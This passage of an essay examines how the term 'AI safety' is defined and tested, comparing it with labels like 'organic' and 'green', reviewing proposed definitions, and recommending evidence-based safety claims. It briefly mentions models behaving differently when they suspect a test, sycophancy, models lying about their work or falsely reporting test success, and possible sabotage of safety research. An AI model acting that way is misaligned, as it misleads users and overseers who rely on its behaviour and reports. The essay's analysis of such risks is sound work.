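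"Safety" meets none of the conditions in full. ISO and IEC have a definition that engineers accept, but AI developers do not have to follow it, and OpenAI has published a very different one. Outsiders can run some tests. For example, researchers posed as teenagers and asked ChatGPT about drugs. To check most claims, though, outsiders would need logs and internal results that only the developer has. The law on deception provides a penalty, but the states' cases against OpenAI are undecided.

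Five examples are too few to show which condition matters most, especially since each word had a different history. But penalties seem to have mattered less than one might expect. The SEC fined companies for lying about AI, and the word became no clearer. "End-to-end encrypted" kept its meaning even though the FTC collected no money from Zoom. Experts agreed on what that term meant, and a few researchers could test a product against it within days. Citizen Lab's test depended on that agreement and would have proved nothing if cryptographers had accepted Zoom's idea of an end point.

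### Where the comparison fails

Safety depends on who uses a product and for what, while end-to-end encryption does not. To find out whether Zoom's meetings were end-to-end encrypted, Citizen Lab only had to establish who had the keys, and the answer was the same for every meeting. But its advice on whether to use Zoom varied. The researchers advised against it for governments, health services and activists with secrets to protect, but saw no great cause for concern if people used it to keep up with friends. The acceptable risk differed because a spy would gain much more from a cabinet meeting than from a chat between friends.

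"Safe" can't be defined the way "end-to-end encrypted" is, because no single limit on risk would suit both a chatbot that advises on drug doses and one that suggests films.

The "organic" label certifies a process. An inspector checks what the farmer did to the land and doesn't have to determine whether the food makes anyone healthier. Somebody could certify an AI developer in the same way, by checking that it ran certain tests and that its safety staff had the power to stop a release. This would be worth knowing, but it wouldn't establish that the product was safe, because a developer can follow every step of a procedure and still release something dangerous. Certifying the process is enough for a shopper who wants food grown without synthetic pesticides, but not for a parent who wants a chatbot that won't harm their child.

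Tests of a model can also be less dependable than tests of a key. Volkswagen advertised "clean diesel" cars while 11 million of its vehicles contained software that cheated on emissions tests. NRDC reports that the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides in normal use. Researchers at West Virginia University had discovered the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. A language model might behave better under test even if nobody planned it, because it may treat the situation as a possible test, as Astra sometimes did. Outsiders need to see how both cars and models behave in ordinary use, which is harder to arrange for chatbots because the conversations are private.

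"Green" is the closest match for "safe". Both words cover several kinds of harm, and reducing one may increase another. Lighter packaging may be harder to recycle, and stricter refusals may turn away somebody in an emergency. Both words also depend on what the product is being compared with. The match is discouraging because "green" is one of the two words on the list that have not recovered at all, even though specific environmental claims are easier to check than safety claims. A manufacturer can weigh a bottle to show that it contains 25% less plastic, but nobody has an equally simple way to measure how a month of conversations with a chatbot changes the risk to a depressed teenager.

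## Proposals for where to draw the line

Nobody controls the word "safety" in AI the way the Department of Agriculture controls "organic", but several researchers have proposed definitions, and others would replace the word. Some of the definitions describe a field of research and others describe what it takes for a product to be safe, so they conflict less than they seem to.

### Preventing harm from AI

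Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a broad definition, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. They are asking which concept would be best to have, and they don't claim that researchers consistently use the term this way. They judge each candidate by whether it explains why the field's central projects belong together and whether adopting it would help to reduce harm.

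Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare their definition with two narrower ones. One limits AI safety to catastrophes caused by future systems, and the other treats it as a branch of safety engineering. They object to the first on the grounds that much of the field's central research applies to harms of any size. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from, so it would be odd to assign the two problems to different fields. The engineering definition would exclude philosophical work on whether an intelligent agent would have reasons to seek power, since engineers' methods don't suit that question.

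For the second purpose, they imagine three research communities. The first supports whichever projects it expects to prevent the most harm, the second gives priority to future catastrophes, and the third accepts only engineering. The last two set some projects aside no matter how much harm those projects would prevent, so they will probably prevent less harm in total. A critic might worry that the first community would neglect catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that it would still put work on catastrophes first if that work prevented more harm than the alternatives, though they suspect that it doesn't.

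The argument assumes that people can estimate how much harm each project would prevent. If they can, they gain nothing by ruling projects out in advance. But nobody has a reliable way to estimate the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe, and funders may come to favour projects whose benefits are easy to measure. Reserving some money for preventing catastrophes could then prevent more harm. Still, a foundation can do this without limiting the word "safety" to catastrophes.

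The broad definition covers bias, misinformation, privacy, the use of artists' work without consent, the concentration of wealth, terrorism and systems that escape control. It leaves out research on who may legitimately hold power over AI, on justice for people AI has already harmed, and on using AI to create new kinds of political representation, because none of that work mainly aims to prevent harm.

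The word "aims" makes Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition hard to use for judging a company's claims. A developer can say that all its work on accuracy aims to prevent harm, and outsiders cannot check whether that is true. People can also mislabel work without lying. Ren and colleagues describe "safety by association", in which people assume that research is relevant to safety because a safety team or a famous safety researcher published it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition works well for organising a field, which was their purpose, but someone reading a product announcement needs to know what the work achieved.

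### Definitions from engineering and measurement

Habli defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI", which is the standard engineering definition applied to AI. Because this definition describes a condition rather than a field, the objection to the engineering view of the field doesn't apply to it. A philosopher's paper on power-seeking could help bring about that condition without being engineering.

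Habli concentrates on physical and psychological harm. He leaves open whether discrimination and misinformation belong under safety or responsible AI, provided that somebody considers them. He also notes that freedom from unacceptable risk is rarely certain, so anyone who claims it should say how confident they are and give the protective measures, assumptions and gaps in knowledge behind that confidence. For example, developers often compare a medical AI system with clinicians' past performance, which may be a poor guide to new situations.

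Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, want a definition of AI safety that includes ordinary engineering. They think tying the term to human extinction puts off researchers who have other reasons for doing the work, misleads the public, and leads people who doubt the extinction risk to resist safety measures in general. To see what the field studies, they searched two databases of academic papers in November 2023 and added papers linked to 11 influential ones. They kept 383 of the 2,783 papers and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training examples, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, including a few papers on extinction.

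Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, adds that about two-thirds of the papers proposed or tested concrete remedies. She wants laws to target observable failures, because societies may never agree on the probability of extinction but can agree that self-driving cars should obey speed limits. Some critics object that today's fixes won't work on a superintelligent system. She replies that aircraft inspection also improved gradually, as people learned from failures. That is a good reason to start now, but people could learn from plane crashes because no crash threatened humanity as a whole, and a superintelligent system's failure might.

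The review shows that a lot of practical work is called AI safety. Its breadth comes partly from the search terms, which included "robust" and "align" as well as "safe". Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the search also left out online forums and most unreviewed papers, where much of the discussion of extinction takes place. Some of the work they include is hard to distinguish from product development. For example, their noise category covers poor classification performance, and one of their representative papers is about training language models to follow instructions. They excluded papers that gave no safety motivation, but this is another test of stated aims.

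Ren and colleagues draw the line by measurement, defining AI safety as a set of research goals that are "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly limits itself to technical research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". Both would exclude a gain that came only from training a larger model. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their boundary will move, since a problem that needs special work today may disappear as models improve. Work on the same problem could therefore count as safety one year and as capability the next. A research funder can accept that change, but it would confuse customers.

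### Replacing the word

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on extinction risk, thinks the word "safety" can make people aim for the wrong thing. He wants AI to bring about a very good future, which requires more than not killing everyone. The word may lead people to think they have succeeded when they have built a system that is safe only because it can't do anything useful. It also attracts people who oppose taking any risk, even for a much larger benefit.

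Soares calls an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system about as capable as people across most intellectual work, "safe" if deploying it carries at most a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. This standard is far looser than any an engineer would accept for a household appliance, and very different from what a parent would understand by a "safe" chatbot. Soares reasons that nearly all the difficulty lies in getting from almost certain disaster to an even chance, and that anyone who managed this with a useful system could probably reduce the risk much further.

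Soares prefers "alignment", though he admits its meaning is slipping too. Another researcher recalls a colleague who said he just did alignment and not "crazy safety stuff", and guesses that the colleague might have said the opposite five years earlier. Ren and colleagues record the complaint that alignment has come to mean "business alignment", or matching customers' preferences about summaries and code. Khlaaf thinks alignment shouldn't even count as a part of safety.

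Some people who worry about extinction would rather say "AGI safety". This would distinguish losing control of advanced systems from problems like unfair bank loans, as Yudkowsky wanted. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini found researchers who already use "AGI safety" and "AI safety" interchangeably. There is also no agreed test for AGI, so a developer could decide for itself when the term applies to its products.

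Andrew Ng, who wrote the "laptop safety" essay, proposes the term "responsible AI" instead. *The Difference Between AI Safety and Responsible AI* argues that "AI safety" wrongly suggests that the technology itself is dangerous. Ng wants to focus on harmful applications, such as fake pornographic images of real people and addictive products, and he expects the change to bring AI's benefits sooner. But he still has to call some applications "unsafe", the word he wants to avoid. "Responsible" also describes a company's conduct, which is even harder to test than its product. The three developers whose websites De and colleagues studied already wrote a lot about responsibility and much less about who would be accountable for harm.

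Companies will be tempted to stretch any replacement for "safety" that earns public trust in the same way. Testing the work that a label describes may be more useful than changing the label.

### Four tests applied to five tasks

The definitions, and the earlier distinction between safety and product quality work, suggest four tests.

- Hazard test: does the work reduce a named hazard?
- Balance test: does it improve safety more than capability?
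- Sales test: would the company do it anyway to sell its product? If so, the work looks less like safety.
- Release test: could a bad result stop a release?

The answers below are judgements, based on the evidence about current and earlier models.

| Task | Reduces a named hazard? | Improves safety more than capability? | Would happen anyway for sales? | Could stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
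| Fewer factual errors in a coding assistant | Only in some uses, such as medical devices | Probably not | Yes | Yes at OpenAI, on paper |
| Fewer needless refusals | Rarely, for example after an overdose | No | Yes | Possibly, for commercial reasons |
| Less sycophancy | Yes, for people in a mental health crisis | Probably | Partly | Yes at OpenAI, since 2025 |
| Blocking help with biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Mostly not | Yes |
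| Detecting deception by a model | Only if somebody acts on the finding | Probably, but there is little evidence | Partly | Yes, if the developer sets a limit |

All four tests favour counting the work on biological weapons as safety. In Ren and colleagues' study, more capable models knew more that could help someone make a weapon, so the danger grows unless developers act. Few customers will pay extra for a block on such help, and biologists may find it a nuisance, although a company also has its reputation to protect. However, Habli's terms would put this work under security, because the harm is intentional. A definition that separates accidents from attacks is useful for choosing a remedy, but it doesn't match what developers report under "safety".

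Reducing needless refusals fails or nearly fails every test, except in the rare cases in which a refusal endangers someone.

Suppose the coding assistant writes software for insulin pumps, and an error could make a pump deliver ten times the right dose. Reducing such errors counts as safety work under two of the tests, because it reduces a named hazard and because OpenAI has promised to treat hallucinations as a possible reason to block a release. It doesn't count under the other two, because accuracy tends to rise with general capability and programmers will pay for code that works.

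The sales test and the release test both give different results for sycophancy at different times, even though the danger to somebody in a crisis stayed the same. Before OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update, users' ratings and trial results gave it a commercial reason to make the model more flattering. Once it had to withdraw the update, it had a commercial reason to make the model less flattering. The result of the release test changed because OpenAI made sycophancy a possible reason to block a launch only after the withdrawal.

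Detecting deception reduces harm only if people act on what they find. If a developer finds that a model lies about its work and releases it unchanged, the hazard remains. The balance test is also hard to apply to deception detection. The MASK results suggest that greater capability alone will not make models honest, but they don't measure how well anyone can catch a lie. Businesses will pay for an agent that truthfully reports whether it ran the tests on its code, but they have less reason to pay for a check on whether a model would sabotage its developer's safety research.

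### What each test gets wrong

The hazard test is too easy to pass. Almost any improvement reduces some hazard, since even a faster chatbot might help someone in an emergency. A developer therefore has to say how likely and how severe the harm was before the change, and how much the change reduced it. The test also puts exploratory research at a disadvantage, because Khlaaf wants engineers to search for dangers nobody foresaw, which they can't name before they start.

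A problem with the balance test is that its result for the same model can depend on whether capability is measured by right answers or wrong ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model gives dangerous answers 7 times in 10,000 instead of 10, while its score on a general test rises from 80% to 90%. Dangerous answers have fallen by 30% and the score has risen by 12.5%, so safety seems to have improved more. But the share of wrong answers on the general test has fallen from 20% to 10%, a drop of 50%, and by that measure capability has improved more.

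A better method is to compare the model with others of similar capability. If models that score 90% usually give 6 dangerous answers in 10,000, a model that gives 7 is slightly worse than expected, despite its improvement. If they usually give 12, the developer has probably worked specifically on reducing the danger. However, a reduction in dangerous answers protects people just as well whether it comes from that work or from greater general capability.

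Seat belts are an obvious counterexample to the sales test. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959 and spent decades selling cars on their reputation for safety. The belts held people in their seats in a crash whether Volvo fitted them out of concern or for profit. So a commercial motive doesn't determine whether something is safety equipment, though it does affect how much credit the company deserves. Volvo also let other carmakers use its patent, giving up a competitive advantage, which is better evidence of its motives than fitting belts to its own cars.

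The motive also matters to regulators, because companies will probably provide a safety feature without being forced to if customers reward it. But American law has required seat belts in new cars since 1968, so even a feature that helps sell cars may need a rule before everyone gets it.

The release test depends on which risks a company has chosen to include in its framework. *Whose Safety?* adopts a narrow definition of AI safety, centred on misuse, loss of control and catastrophe in highly capable systems, because that definition governs which risks trigger action under developers' own frameworks. It says explicitly that this does not settle whether racial harm "really" belongs to safety. If a company leaves discrimination out of its framework, work on discrimination will fail the release test, however many people lose jobs or loans to it. Using the test to define safety would therefore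 let developers decide what counts as safety.

A company can also set a limit so high that no model is likely to reach it, or keep the limit vague, a complaint thezvi made about Anthropic's biological tests. Many problems unrelated to safety can also stop a release, including high running costs and a copyright dispute. The release test is therefore good evidence that a company takes a result seriously, but poor evidence that the result is about safety.

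None of the tests can define safety alone, and adding up the answers wouldn't help, because the tests suit different decisions. A foundation with a limited research budget should give the most weight to the balance test, since companies will improve general capability without its money. The sales and release tests are more useful to an engineer deciding whether a company means what it says. The hazard test matters most for a patient or a parent, because it is the only one that starts with what could happen to them.

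### Stating the harm, the use and the evidence

A more modest proposal is to keep the broad word but require anyone who claims that a model is safe, or safer than the last one, to state which harm they mean, in what use, and on what evidence. "Safety" could remain in the names of conferences, departments and system card chapters, where a loose term that different groups can share, as Tech Policy Press describes it, works well.

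Safety engineers already do this at length in a safety case, which covers one application in one setting. British nuclear regulation formally introduced the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Engineers begin a safety case early in development and update it until the system is retired. They often draw the argument as a diagram so readers can see which evidence supports which claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviews how people build such cases for AI and tries to assemble reusable patterns of claims, arguments and evidence.

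The insulin pump example shows how this works, again with invented numbers. The developer claims that its coding assistant is acceptably safe for drafting pump software that an engineer will review. The harm is an overdose. As evidence, the developer reports that the assistant made no dangerous dosing errors in 3,000 realistic test tasks.

A clean record doesn't mean that the error rate is zero. If the test tasks are independent and typical of real use, and none of them fails, the true rate could still be as high as about

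3 ÷ number of tests

at 95% confidence. For 3,000 tests that is 0.1%, or one in 1,000. If the pump's manufacturer used the assistant for 5,000 pieces of code, as many as five dangerous errors would be consistent with the evidence. The case therefore needs another step, an argument that the reviewing engineer would catch them. If separate tests showed that reviewers catch 90% of such errors, the expected number would fall to at most 0.5. Somebody other than the developer, such as a medical regulator, would then have to decide whether that is acceptable for the people who wear the pumps.

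The developer in the example also can't make claims about pump software that nobody reviews, or about other medical devices, because it has no evidence about them. The phrase "safer code" would hide those limits.

Most announcements don't need a full safety case, but a sentence or two can give the same kind of information. The claims below are invented.

| Vague claim | Claim that somebody could check |
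|---|---|
| "Our safest coding assistant yet" | In 3,000 test tasks for insulin pump software, it made no error that would cause an overdose |
| "Safer, with fewer refusals" | It now gives emergency advice in 98 of 100 test conversations about overdoses, up from 81 |
| "Safer conversations" | In 500 simulated conversations with users describing delusions, it endorsed the delusion in 6, down from 40 |
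| "Strong biological safeguards" | Over two weeks, 20 specialists trying to get round the safeguards obtained no complete answer to 50 dangerous questions |
| "More honest" | When a test tool was broken, it falsely reported success in 1% of tasks, down from 10% |

A developer can still abuse this format by reporting only a harm on which its model improved. A model that endorses fewer delusions may have become worse at responding to people who talk about suicide. Readers would need the results for the other main hazards of the same use, including any bad results. The numbers would also come from the developer unless outsiders could run the tests. Calling two sentences a "safety case" would repeat the borrowing that Khlaaf and Myers West criticise, so developers should call them a statement of evidence.

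A developer can't establish that a general-purpose chatbot is safe for every use, but it can make separate safety claims for the uses it has tested and say that it has not established safety for the rest. These claims would be less impressive in an advertisement than the word "safe", but a hospital could use them to tell whether anyone had tested the model for the use the hospital intends.
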